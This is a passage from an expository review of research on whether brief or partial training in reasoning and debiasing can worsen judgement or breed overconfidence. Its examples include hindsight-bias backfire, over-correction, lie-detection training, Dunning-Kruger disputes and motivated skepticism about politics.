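Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, or that secretly measured their behaviour in a realistic setting unlike the training. Only 12 papers qualified, and 11 of them used games or videos. Most found that games still reduced bias 4 to 12 weeks later. Only the racing study tested behaviour in a new setting.

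Korteling and colleagues therefore suspect that people often learn a "trick" for one kind of task without changing how they think. In the racing study, the trick would be to look for evidence against a hypothesis when given one to test. A person could learn this and still remember only the evidence that supports her own opinions. This may be why short courses improve scores on narrow tests of confirmation bias, even though Swaryandini's team found the bias hard to change.

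The experiments by Morewedge and colleagues suggest that training people to avoid some forms of a bias also helps them avoid others. Their test covered six forms of confirmation bias, and the game taught only three. Straight after the game, players had improved about equally on the taught and untaught forms. Eight weeks later, the improvement was 0.24 standard deviations on the taught forms and 0.65 on the untaught ones. There was no sign that learning to avoid one form made people worse at avoiding another. But the tests were questionnaires about bias, which Korteling and colleagues did not count as evidence of transfer to real decisions.

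In another of the 12 papers, Aczel and colleagues asked trainees whether a course on statistical biases had affected their decisions. Four weeks after the course, 58% of those who had practised spotting similarities between problems remembered deciding something differently because of it, compared with 32% of those who had only learned about the biases and how to reduce them. However, people may misremember the reasons for their decisions, and the changed decisions weren't necessarily better.

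More recent trials in African schools provide stronger evidence that the effects of lessons can last. Teachers in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda gave ten lessons on how to judge claims about medical treatments. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* combines the three trials, which randomly assigned 244 schools with 11,344 students to teach the lessons or not, and followed up 73% of the students. *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* reports that in Rwanda, 50.5% of the students who were taught the lessons passed a critical thinking test a year later, compared with 19.5% of those who weren't. The multiple-choice test measured whether students retained the ideas, not whether they made better choices about their own health.

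### What the trials could have missed

Most of these trials used only one amount of training and tested people soon afterwards, on the kind of problem they had just practised. The results would not have shown a temporary dip in performance or any harm to other judgements.

Bishop's course would be a good place to look for a dip in judgement. After the commitment phase, students believe in a rule but have had little practice at recognizing where it applies. They might dismiss every causal claim, or quit every project that becomes difficult. A test a few weeks into the semester could have detected this, but Bishop and colleagues tested only at the beginning and the end. The forecasting results are averaged over a whole tournament, which could also hide a few bad weeks at the start.

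Korteling and colleagues count four game experiments in which some people played once and others twice. In three of them, playing twice reduced bias more, and people who played once generally did better than before playing. But even a single play was a complete lesson with feedback, so the comparison can't show what happens to someone who stops halfway. In an experiment by Shaw and colleagues, a training video slightly increased confirmation bias, but by no more than chance could explain.

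Harm outside the trained task has received even less attention. *Do studies of interventions to improve laypeople's critical thinking about health choices* (Oxman, Cusack and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 reports and found one that had measured a possible harm. It tested whether a health website made people feel pressured to take part in medical decisions, and found no clear effect. *The effects of teaching strategies on learning to think critically* looked at critical thinking in general and found that 99% of 326 reviews of research on teaching methods did not consider harmful effects.

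When researchers have asked about problems with the teaching, people have reported some. Oxman and colleagues report that some students in Rwanda misunderstood the health lessons or applied them wrongly. Across the three African trials, partial understanding and misunderstanding were the most common undesirable effects found in interviews and classroom observations. The follow-up a year later measured how often students acted on misunderstandings, but only in schools that had the lessons. Students who never had the lessons also misunderstand health claims, so we can't tell from these figures whether the teaching made such mistakes more or less common.

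## Which techniques have made people's judgements worse?

Debiasing training helps a little on average, but psychologists have described techniques that did harm. The best-known case, which is also one of the least reliable, involves a remedy for hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was.

### Thinking of too many alternatives

The usual advice against hindsight bias is to think of reasons why things could have turned out differently. In early studies, this reduced the bias but did not remove it. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, suspected that the advice could harm people who followed it diligently. Someone who tries to think of many reasons will soon find it difficult, and may conclude that there are few.

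In their main experiment, 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group did not learn who won. The others learned that one side had won, and most of them then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. Finally, they estimated what chance they would have given the winner if they had not known the result.

| Group | Average estimate of the winner's chance |
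|---|---|
| Did not know the result | 48% |
| Knew the result, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew the result, asked for two alternatives | 54% |
| Knew the result, asked for ten alternatives | 68% |

Students who did not know the result estimated the chance that one side or the other had won. Knowing the result added 10 points to the estimate, and trying to list ten alternatives added another 10. Students asked for ten alternatives thought of nearly nine on average, but found the task much harder than those asked for two did. The harder students found it, the more likely they thought the actual result was. Similarly, in an earlier experiment with 56 students, those asked for ten alternatives gave the losing side a 24% chance of having won, compared with 45% among those asked for two.

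The exercise harmed the students who did the most of it, while those who did a little were no worse off than those who did none. Even taken at face value, then, these results don't look much like a valley. The small improvement from listing two alternatives could be due to chance.

Sanna and Schwarz (2003), in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, looked for a way to prevent the harm. They asked people for 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have ended differently. Listing 12 increased hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, for whom it tended to reduce the bias. If this is right, the original advice should have included a warning that difficulty in thinking of alternatives is little evidence of how many exist.

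There are serious reasons to doubt both hindsight papers. Lawrence Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012, after the psychologist Uri Simonsohn reported odd statistical patterns in his work. Journals retracted eight of his papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*, including one about how feelings of ease affect judgements of the past. The two hindsight papers were not retracted. But in Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack examined nine effects from Sanna's unretracted work on ease of recall, including the hindsight experiments. All nine were larger than one standard deviation, which is far from typical of other researchers' results. Norbert Schwarz, who co-wrote the hindsight papers, replied that he had no reason to think the findings would not replicate, since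 they fitted a large body of other studies, and that he had not been present when the experiments were run.

Those studies are also disputed. In the first, Schwarz and others asked people to recall either 6 or 12 occasions when they had been assertive. Those who had to recall 12 rated themselves less assertive, apparently because the task felt hard. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, pooled 263 studies of this effect and found an average correlation of 0.25, or about half a standard deviation. They estimated that journals' tendency to publish positive results had inflated the effect, but that at least two thirds of it was real.

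Schimmack reanalysed the same data in Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021). When he gave larger studies more weight, the corrected average was almost exactly zero. He also collected 128 published tests, 83% of which were statistically significant. From the pattern of results, he estimated that only about 8% would have been significant if researchers had published every test they ran.

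Large replications support Schimmack. He cites one by Yeager and colleagues with 1,323 Americans, which did not find the effect. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer, 2021) repeated the assertiveness experiment with 661 people and did not find it either. The paper also reports three studies of eyewitnesses' confidence. In three of the four studies, people who had to produce more examples found the task harder, as the theory predicts, but their judgements did not change.

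These replications tested other judgements, so the backfire in hindsight could still be real. But it depends on unusually strong results from a researcher with eight retractions and on a mechanism that large studies have failed to confirm, so it is not a good reason to stop considering alternatives.

### Correcting by too much

People who learn that they have a bias may try to subtract it from their judgements. To do this well, they need to know how large the bias is, and they rarely do. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes a 1994 review by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, who looked at studies in which researchers warned people about something that might distort their judgement. Some warnings removed the distortion, some did nothing, and others led people to correct too little or too much.

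One example is priming, in which an earlier task puts an idea into someone's head. People who have just been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. When they realize why kindness is on their minds, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they would have without the earlier task. Many priming experiments have since failed to replicate, so this example needs some caution.

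Over-correction does not always do net harm. Suppose an examiner gives neat handwriting 4 marks too many. If she takes off 6, neat students end up 2 marks short, which is still fairer than before. If she takes off 10, they end up 6 marks short, which is worse. In general, if the bias is *b* and the correction is *c*, the remaining error is

|*b* − *c*|,

which is smaller than the original error whenever *c* is more than 0 and less than 2*b*. An examiner can therefore overestimate her bias by almost 100% and still gain from correcting it. The danger is greatest when the bias is small, because a modest correction can then exceed twice its size. If she has no bias at all, any correction makes her marking worse.

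Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, tested what people do when they correct for a bias that is small or absent. They theorised that people adjust for the bias they believe they have, whatever its actual size. In the first of two experiments, 120 students at Ohio State University read an interview with a speaker, then his speech in favour of compulsory exams for final-year students. In the interview, the speaker, who had worked at the rival University of Michigan, either praised Ohio State's students or called them less mature than Michigan's.

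Students who received no warning favoured the exams more when they liked the speaker, by 0.53 points on a standardized scale. Other students read a warning, just before giving their opinions, not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them. They favoured the exams more when they disliked the speaker, by 0.30 points. This reversed bias was smaller than the original one and could have been due to chance. The warned students were still just as sensitive to the quality of the speaker's arguments, so the warning had not made them careless or generally suspicious.

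The second experiment, with 56 students, included people who had little bias to correct. Half the students believed the exams might start the following year, which gave them good reason to read the speech carefully. The other half believed the exams were ten years away and had to memorize a seven-digit number as they read. Among students who received no warning, the distracted ones were much more favourable when they liked the speaker than when they didn't (12.1 against 6.0, on a scale from −16 to 16), while liking the speaker made little difference to the careful readers (9.0 against 8.4).

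The warning had a similar effect on both groups. Across all the warned students, those who disliked the speaker were more favourable to the exams than those who liked the speaker (11.6 against 9.3). The careful readers had corrected for an influence that had barely affected them, and so acquired a bias in the opposite direction. This is the clearest example of a debiasing instruction making good judges worse, but each condition had only seven students, so the result needs a larger replication.

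Midway through the second experiment, Michigan beat a previously undefeated Ohio State team at football, so Petty and colleagues separately analysed the students who took part after the match, as an unplanned third test. The warning made no difference to these students, which suggests that warnings about bias may be least effective for the people who most need them. The students also reported making less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker, perhaps because they thought those feelings were justified.

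People can also overcorrect when they discard information they have already used. The journal article *Overcorrection* describes a study in which people compared two job candidates. Both had two positive references, and one also had a negative reference that turned out to be irrelevant. Without it, the evidence for the two was the same, but people rated the candidate with the discarded reference more highly. Discarding the negative reference had apparently raised their opinion of that candidate by more than the reference had lowered it.

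These people had been warned about a problem or had noticed it themselves, but none had taken a course or been told how far to adjust. They therefore resemble someone who has read one article about a bias more than someone who has practised with feedback. An examiner, for example, could get feedback by re-marking some scripts in typed form, and would soon learn how much the handwriting had affected the marks.

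### Learning the wrong signs of lying

Police in many countries learn to judge whether suspects are lying by how they speak and behave. Kassin and Fong (1999), in *I'm Innocent!*, tested whether such training works. They had 16 people commit a mock crime, such as shoplifting or breaking into a computer, or do something similar but innocent. All 16 denied the crime under interrogation. Forty students watched videos of the interrogations. Half of the students had first been trained in the Reid technique, a method American police use.

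Neither group could reliably tell the guilty from the innocent. The trained students were less accurate than the untrained ones but more confident, so their calibration was also worse. They gave more reasons for their judgements, so someone who saw only their explanations might have thought that the training had worked.

Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, showed 49 law enforcement investigators the same interrogations that students had judged in an earlier study. The investigators were no more accurate than the students, but they were more confident and more likely to judge an innocent suspect guilty. The comparison suggested that training and experience had not changed people's ability to tell truth from lies, but had made them more inclined to answer "lying".

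This tendency might reflect a general distrust of what people say, or a readiness to think them guilty. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) used confessions to separate these explanations in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*. An investigator who distrusts everyone should reject confessions, while one who expects guilt should accept them. Male prisoners confessed on tape either to their own crime or to one that another prisoner had committed. 61 students and 57 investigators judged ten confessions, half of them true.

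| | Students | Investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 59% | 48% |
| True confessions believed | 63% | 64% |
| False confessions believed | 46% | 67% |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | 6.2 | 7.4 |

The investigators tended to judge people guilty. They believed false confessions slightly more often than true ones, so their judgements were no help in telling the two apart on these tapes. Both groups scored about 11 points higher when they only heard the confessions than when they also saw them, which is consistent with the visible signs people look for being misleading.

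Investigators and students differ in many ways besides training, such as age and the kind of people they meet at work. Kassin and colleagues therefore compared the 33 investigators who had received special training in interviewing or detecting lies with the 24 who had not. The trained investigators believed more false confessions. They were also slightly less accurate overall, but that difference could be due to chance. Officers choose such training or are chosen for it, so even this comparison doesn't show that training made their judgements worse.

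A bias towards guilt could be reasonable in a police station, where perhaps most suspects who confess are guilty. In a second experiment, Kassin and colleagues told people in advance that exactly half of the confessions were true. This removed the investigators' bias towards guilt, but they became no better at telling true confessions from false ones and no less confident.

The likely reason is that lying has few reliable signs. Researchers have looked at 158 possible signs, and most had no connection with lying, while the rest had only a weak one. A student who learns to watch for nervous movements has learned a bad method rather than part of a sound one, and further practice will make her more fluent in it. These studies are therefore better evidence that teaching a bad method does harm than that stopping early does.

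On average, training people to detect lies has improved their judgements. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, combined 30 studies that compared trained people with untrained ones. Training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, with a gain of 0.42 for lies and only 0.06 for truths. If training had merely made people more suspicious, they would have recognized fewer truths than untrained people did, so the average gain seems to come mostly from getting better at telling lies from truths.

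Training in what liars and truth-tellers say helped more than training in tone of voice or body language, which had only small effects. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues similarly found that a commercial-style course in spotting micro-expressions, the brief facial movements that supposedly reveal a hidden emotion, did not make people better at detecting lies. They randomly assigned 90 people to that course, a bogus one or no training. Those who took the real course were not clearly worse either, so Kassin and Fong's result, which came from only 40 observers, may overstate how often bad cues lower accuracy.

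### Good rules in the wrong place

A sound rule can also mislead people who apply it to the wrong question. Statistics students learn to calculate a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. This is a rough way to avoid mistaking luck for a discovery, but it is easy to misread as a rule that there is no difference when the p-value is 0.05 or higher.

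In *Blinding Us to the Obvious?* (2016), Blakeley McShane and David Gal gave published researchers a summary of an imaginary trial with cancer patients. Patients in one group lived for an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis, and those in the other for 7.5 months. McShane and Gal asked the researchers which group had lived longer on average. The correct answer is the first group, whatever the p-value. Most answered correctly when the summary gave a p-value of 0.01, but when it gave 0.27, most said that there was no difference or that nobody could tell. The p-value had much less influence on students who had never studied statistics.

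McShane and Gal tried several wordings of the question, including one that asked only about the patients in the trial, and researchers still made the mistake. This makes it less likely that they answered "nobody can tell" because they thought the question was whether the treatment works in general, where that answer would be sensible. The mistake was less common when researchers were asked to make a choice based on the evidence, especially one with personal consequences, so they may reason better about a drug they might take than about a result they read in a journal. The participants were experienced scientists, so if the rule had made their judgement worse, years of further work had not corrected it.

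Games about misinformation raise a similar problem. In *Bad News*, players pretend to run a dishonest news site and learn techniques such as stirring up anger and impersonating experts. *Go Viral!* does the same for false claims about COVID-19. Both games are meant to help players recognize these tricks later. Early studies found that players rated false news as less reliable after playing, which suggested that the games worked.

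Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed the data from five of these studies, using a method that separates discrimination from response bias. When the true and false items were comparable, the games had not improved discrimination. Players had become more inclined to call any item false, so they could make more mistakes when most of the news is true.

The games' designers and their colleagues responded with new data. Leder and colleagues (2024) found that discrimination improved when they added a short exercise in which players judged examples and learned whether they were right. Simchon and colleagues later pooled 33 experiments, with about 37,000 participants, on games and other ways of teaching people about manipulation. They found better discrimination on average and no general shift towards calling news false. One member of the team, Sander van der Linden, helped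 to design the games, but the analysis used the same kind of method as the critics.

The two findings are compatible. The larger analysis makes it unlikely that teaching people about manipulation usually just makes them suspicious, but the original games could still have done so when players got no practice at recognizing true news. Hauch and colleagues found something similar with lies. People who learned only the signs of truthfulness got better at recognizing truths but not lies. People seem to improve at the judgement they practise, so a course that shows them only frauds doesn't teach them to recognize what is genuine.

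### Which of these are cases of half-learned reasoning?

Over-correction is the best example of partial training making judgement worse, because a person who knows that a bias exists, but not how large it is, can do worse than someone who has never heard of it. The hindsight experiments would be another example if their results were reliable, since people who discounted the feeling of difficulty avoided the harm. Researchers who misread p-values would also fit, although they went their whole careers without learning what they were missing.

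The lie-detection students learned to look for signs that do not distinguish liars from honest people, so they could have completed the whole course and still been worse off.

The investigators' lean towards guilt and the game players' distrust of news are shifts in response bias, which are harmful in some settings but not in others. None of these studies followed people through a first lesson that made their judgements worse and a later one that improved them, so even the results on over-correction show only a decline.

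## Does a little training make people overconfident?

Beginners can become overconfident even while their judgements are improving. The best evidence comes from *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), a paper by the psychologists Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning. Unlike the studies of over-correction, their study followed the same people through the early stages of learning.

### A surge after the first few cases

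In four of the six studies, people learned an unfamiliar task, such as diagnosing "zombie diseases" that the researchers had made up. They read a patient's symptoms, gave a diagnosis and found out whether they were right before seeing the next patient. The symptoms were helpful but imperfect, so even a good diagnostician should have stayed somewhat unsure, according to an article by Dunning and a co-author quoted in Hot Air's *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022).

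According to Annie Duke's *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*, people were slightly underconfident at first. They thought 50% of their diagnoses were right, when 55% were. After a few patients, their confidence rose sharply and overtook their accuracy, then levelled off for a while before rising again. Their accuracy improved slowly throughout, so the early surge in confidence made their calibration worse but not their diagnoses.

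Sanchez and Dunning traced the surge in confidence to theories that people formed after only a few cases. Many of these theories contained errors, which later cases exposed. A poor theory can look good at first by chance. Someone who is right 55% of the time has about a one in six chance of getting the first three cases right.

This study comes closest to finding a valley of those discussed so far. People started out well calibrated, became overconfident, and then partly recovered as their accuracy caught up. The recovery may not have lasted, since their confidence began to rise again. They were also learning one task from practice and feedback, not taking a course in reasoning.

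Many websites illustrate beginners' overconfidence with a curve in which confidence rises sharply at the start and then collapses. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* points out that this curve is fictional. Sanchez and Dunning's learners had an early peak of overconfidence, but their confidence then stopped rising for a while instead of collapsing.

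The other two studies used surveys of financial literacy. People's ratings of their own financial knowledge rose quickly with age in young adulthood, levelled off, and rose again in late adulthood, while their actual knowledge rose slowly and steadily. This resembles the pattern in the diagnosis task, but the surveys compared people of different ages, who also differ in wealth and in when they grew up.

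### Five minutes of medical information

In a more recent experiment, *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, Hong, Son and Kim (2026) randomly assigned 86 students to three groups and asked them to diagnose patients with real illnesses such as measles and meningitis. One group got no extra information, another studied a sheet of diseases and their symptoms for five minutes, and the third could consult the sheet throughout.

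The students saw each patient's symptoms in three stages. At each stage they chose one of four diagnoses and rated their confidence from 25% to 100%. In a second round, with new patients, they could decline to see further symptoms. Overconfidence in this table is average confidence minus the percentage of correct diagnoses, averaged over the three stages.

| | No sheet | Sheet for five minutes | Sheet throughout |
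|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, first round | 16 points | 33 points | 6 points |
| Overconfidence, second round | 19 points | 31 points | 12 points |
| Asked for more symptoms after the first stage | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Asked for more symptoms after the second stage | 45% | 33% | 61% |

In the first round, the students who had studied the sheet for five minutes were also about 9 percentage points less accurate than the other two groups. This accounts for more than half of their extra overconfidence compared with students who had no sheet. Perhaps half-remembered lists of symptoms displaced some sound everyday knowledge. But the three groups were about equally accurate in the second round, so there is only weak evidence that five minutes of study made diagnoses worse. The evidence that it made people overconfident is stronger, because that result appeared in both rounds, though both rounds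 tested the same students.

Hong and colleagues think the main danger is that overconfident people stop looking for information too early. The students who had briefly studied the sheet did stop earlier, but this did not make them less accurate than the others. In the first round, seeing more symptoms had not clearly improved anyone's diagnoses, so students lost little by declining them. Stopping early could harm a real patient whose next symptom points to a different illness.

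The third group had not necessarily learned more than the second. Its students could consult the sheet during the test, and their good calibration might have disappeared without it. So although the results look like a valley, the three groups may not represent three stages of learning.

Confidence can also rise when people have learned almost nothing useful. *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence* (2022) reports that people became more confident that they could land a plane after watching a three-minute video of a pilot landing one.

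### After an introductory course

Longer courses can also make people overestimate what they know. In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, Atir and Dunning (2025) asked students about financial terms that do not exist. After an introductory finance class, students claimed more familiarity with these terms than students in a comparison class did. They were also more confident that they could answer questions about the terms, even when they had an incentive to be accurate.

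*Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Dunning and Patton, 2026) reports that a class on psychology and law had a similar effect. At the end of the class, 83% of students claimed some knowledge of invented legal concepts, many more than in the comparison class. Some of the difference remained two years later.

Students choose their classes, so Atir and Dunning also ran two experiments in which they randomly assigned people to introductory training on GPS or on another topic. Those who learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real material that the training had not covered, even after the researchers accounted for their test performance.

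Atir and Dunning suggest that this happens because people feel more expert after a course, and because they have learned enough to think of a plausible meaning for a term they have never seen. A complete beginner would have nothing to base a guess on, but a student who knows what a bond is could reasonably guess at the meaning of "inverse bond margin", a phrase invented for this example, and mistake the guess for a memory.

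In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning combined 17 of their own studies and found that the more people knew about a topic, the less often they claimed to know made-up terms from it. Together with the results from introductory classes, this suggests that such claims increase when people start learning a topic and decline as they gain expertise. To confirm this, researchers would need to follow the same students from their first class to expertise.

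Repeated feedback may also reduce overconfidence. *Grade Expectations* (2018) found that students' predictions of their exam grades tended to become less overconfident over the year. A person who has read one article about a topic may never get the clear correction that exams give students.

### When ten minutes of logic reduced overconfidence

Brief training can also make people judge themselves more accurately. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave 140 students ten logic problems. In a typical problem, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. To test the rule, one must turn over the A and the 4. Many people don't think of the 4, but a vowel on its other side would break the rule.

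The students estimated how many problems they had solved. A random half then spent about ten minutes studying how to solve such problems, while the others did an unrelated task. All of them then looked through their original answers, marked the ones they thought were right and estimated their scores again.

The 37 weakest students had solved 0.3 of the ten problems on average but thought they had solved 5.5. The training greatly improved their estimates.

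| Weakest students | Estimated score, first time | Estimated score, second time | Own answers marked correctly, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 5.3 | 1.0 | 9.3 |
| Untrained | 5.8 | 6.3 | 3.5 |

This result seems to conflict with the early surge in Sanchez and Dunning's study, but the two tasks differed. The logic students re-marked an old test after learning a method that showed exactly which answers were wrong. Sanchez and Dunning's learners diagnosed new patients from symptoms that could mislead them, and no method could make them certain.

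Kruger and Dunning did not give the students a second set of logic problems after the training, so their experiment does not show how accurately the students would have judged their performance on new problems. The weakest students had scored at about the 13th percentile on the test before the training. After it, they still placed their general logical ability at the 44th percentile, meaning above 44% of their classmates. Kruger and Dunning counted this as overestimation, but the estimate might have been roughly accurate by then, because the students had just learned how to solve the problems.

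The two experiments suggest that a lesson is more likely to reduce overconfidence if it gives people a reliable way to check their answers. The students who learned the wrong signs of lying had no such way to check, and they became more confident without becoming more accurate. Training can also improve calibration on uncertain questions, as the probability course did in the forecasting tournaments.

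### Are the least skilled the most overconfident?

Kruger and Dunning's paper is better known for the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that weak performers overestimate themselves more than strong ones do. Their explanation was that people need much the same skills to do a task well as to judge whether they have, so those who lack the skills make mistakes and fail to notice them.

Critics think most of the pattern is a statistical artifact. Suppose nobody in a class has any idea how well they did, and everyone guesses they are at the 60th percentile because most people think they are a little above average. The weakest quarter, who average about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by 48 points, and the strongest quarter, who average about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by 28. The graph would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though the weak and strong students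 have equally little insight into how they did.

Luck makes the pattern stronger. Some people are in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day or got questions that didn't suit them, so their scores understate their ability. If they accurately estimated their usual performance, they would look overconfident. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) argues that the limits of the scale matter too. Students who score 0.3 out of 10 can overestimate their scores by a lot, but can underestimate them by at most 0.3.

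McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, designed a test that reduces these problems. They gave 151 students and graduates 48 visual reasoning puzzles to measure skill and another 90 to measure performance and confidence. Someone who was unlucky on the first set would not usually be unlucky on the second. After each of the 90 puzzles, people rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

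The ratings allowed McIntosh and colleagues to separate knowledge of the puzzles from insight into one's own answers. They measured the first with d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier. For the second they used meta-d′, which is the d′ that a person with perfect insight would need in order to produce the same confidence ratings. The ratio

meta-d′ / d′

shows how much of the information behind people's answers they also used in judging those answers. It is 1 for someone with perfect insight.

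Weak performers had a lower meta-d′, so their confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right. But the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was unrelated to performance, so they used the information they had as well as strong performers did. They were also less confident than strong performers. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern came overwhelmingly from differences in performance and was not evidence that unskilled people especially lack insight.

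In an interview for Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning replied that standard corrections for luck weaken the effect only a little. He also rejected the conclusions of a study that statistically separated the ability to perform from the ability to judge one's performance. He argued that in real life expertise improves both, as the 1999 paper claimed. The disagreement is partly about what needs explaining. McIntosh and colleagues show that weak performers aren't unusually bad at processing information about their answers, but Dunning is right that they still have more trouble spotting their mistakes.

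By contrast, the University of Bath reports that Chris Dawson and David de Meza found that the most able people tended to be the most overconfident. They reanalysed data from thousands of people, allowing for luck in both test scores and predictions.

This dispute is about differences between people of different ability, so it can't settle whether training makes a given person more or less overconfident. The statistical criticism also barely weakens the evidence from the training experiments. Chance does not explain why the trained logic students lowered their estimates so much when equally weak untrained students did not. Sanchez and Dunning found the surge in confidence by following learners over time, without sorting them by score.

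### Intermediate knowledge of science

Surveys suggest that people who know a moderate amount about science may be more overconfident than those who know very little. *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence* (2023), by Lackner and colleagues, examined four large surveys of scientific knowledge covering 30 years in Europe and the United States. It measured overconfidence by how often people gave a wrong answer when they could have said "don't know". For example, someone who gets four questions wrong and says "don't know" to one counts as more confident than someone who gets one wrong and says "don't know" to four.

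Overconfidence was highest among people with intermediate knowledge, who also had the least positive attitudes to science. This fits the idea that learning a little science makes people overconfident and learning more makes them less so, but a survey cannot show that. People with intermediate knowledge may have been more willing to guess before they learned any science. They may also differ from the others in schooling or in how they feel about surveys.

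Guessing could create some of the pattern. On true-or-false questions, a person who knows nothing but never says "don't know" will get about half the answers right, and so will appear to have intermediate knowledge and great confidence. Lackner's institute, LIP (2023), cautions that the study does not imply causality and that the measure may not work for other topics.

The peak also depends on how researchers measure confidence. Light and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues*, asked people to rate their own knowledge. Those most opposed to the scientific consensus knew the least but rated their knowledge highest.

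People who are better with numbers also seem to be better at judging their own understanding. *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting* (Perrin, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a study of 342 people, found that the link between numeracy and scientific reasoning was associated with less overconfidence about how well people had understood science news. Numerate readers were also less likely to mistake a correlation for a cause. This study also compared people at a single point in time, so it doesn't show that teaching people mathematics would make them less overconfident. But it is evidence against the idea that people who reason well are generally more overconfident.

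### Seeing bias in other people

A course on biases could also make people overconfident about their own objectivity. People already tend to have a bias blind spot, meaning they see themselves as less biased than others. In two experiments with 1,057 Canadians and Americans, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022, *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*) asked participants to read descriptions of common biases and rate, from 1 to 7, how much they and the average respondent showed each one. The mean ratings were 4.20 for themselves and 4.73 for the average respondent in the first experiment, and 4.36 and 4.84 in the second.

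Intelligence does not seem to prevent this. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) found larger blind spots among people who reported higher scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and among people who did better on other measures of thinking. Yet these people were generally no less prone to the biases the researchers tested. A later study by Scopelliti and colleagues did not find the same link with SAT scores.

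Mandel and colleagues used a short reasoning test instead of self-reported scores. They again found larger blind spots among the more able, but the correlation was only 0.20 in both experiments, so ability accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. The more able were less biased on three of the six tasks in the second experiment. However, people who thought themselves less prone to a particular bias than others were usually no less prone to it. The exception was the halo effect, in which one good quality influences how people judge someone's other qualities.

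Another possible explanation is that people look for bias in their own thoughts, where it is hard to see, but judge others by their behavior. Mandel and colleagues found only limited support for this. Participants said they relied more on how people generally behave than on thoughts when judging both themselves and others, though the difference was larger for others.

The best-supported explanation was the wording of the questions. The descriptions said that people tend to show a bias, so participants had good reason to think that the average person showed it, but less reason to think that they did themselves. As this explanation predicts, ratings of others varied less than self-ratings and were more often above the midpoint of the scale (74% against 50% of participants in the first experiment). But self-flattery could produce much the same difference, so a better test would compare people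 who had read the descriptions with people who had not.

If the wording does cause the blind spot, a lecture that presents biases as facts about people in general could cause it too. A teacher might avoid this by letting students show a bias themselves before naming it. The first game in Morewedge and colleagues' experiments did this, and the bias blind spot was one of the three biases it taught. The reported fall in bias combines all three, so it doesn't show how much the blind spot shrank.

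A smaller blind spot doesn't always mean better self-knowledge either. Someone who has become less biased than most people would be wrong to rate herself as average. To find out whether a course has made her overconfident, researchers would need to compare her ratings of her own biases with her scores on tests of them, before and after the course.

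## Are better reasoners more biased about politics?

Better reasoners are probably not more biased about politics as a general rule, although for some years the evidence seemed to favour the idea. Yudkowsky worried that knowledge gives people more ways to defend what they already believe. Political scientists found signs of this among students who knew a lot about politics, and a well-known experiment then found something similar among people who were good with numbers. Larger studies have mostly failed to repeat the finding about numbers. Research on news headlines is more divided, and some of it suggests that analytic people are both more accurate and more partisan.

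### Students who knew a lot about politics

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006), the study that Yudkowsky cited, reports one experiment with 126 students and another with 136. Each student considered gun control and affirmative action (policies that favour disadvantaged groups in areas such as hiring). For one issue, the student saw only which group, such as the National Rifle Association or Citizens Against Handguns, was behind each of 16 arguments, and chose eight to read. For the other, the student rated the strength of four arguments in favour and four against.

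Taber and Lodge asked the students to set their feelings aside and told them they would have to explain the issue to others. They also gave the students a 17-question quiz on political facts, such as what share of Congress can override a presidential veto. They then compared the top third of scorers with the bottom third, expecting a sophistication effect, with more bias in the top third.

When they could choose what to read, 70 to 75% of the arguments the knowledgeable students picked were from groups they agreed with. Those who opposed stricter gun control typically read six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side. Knowledgeable students also spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, and most of the thoughts they wrote down about these arguments were criticisms.

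Their ratings of the arguments were less consistent. The table shows how closely students' ratings followed their initial attitudes. A value of 0 means attitudes made no difference, and higher values mean more bias.

| | Least knowledgeable | Most knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, first experiment | −0.23 | 0.67 |
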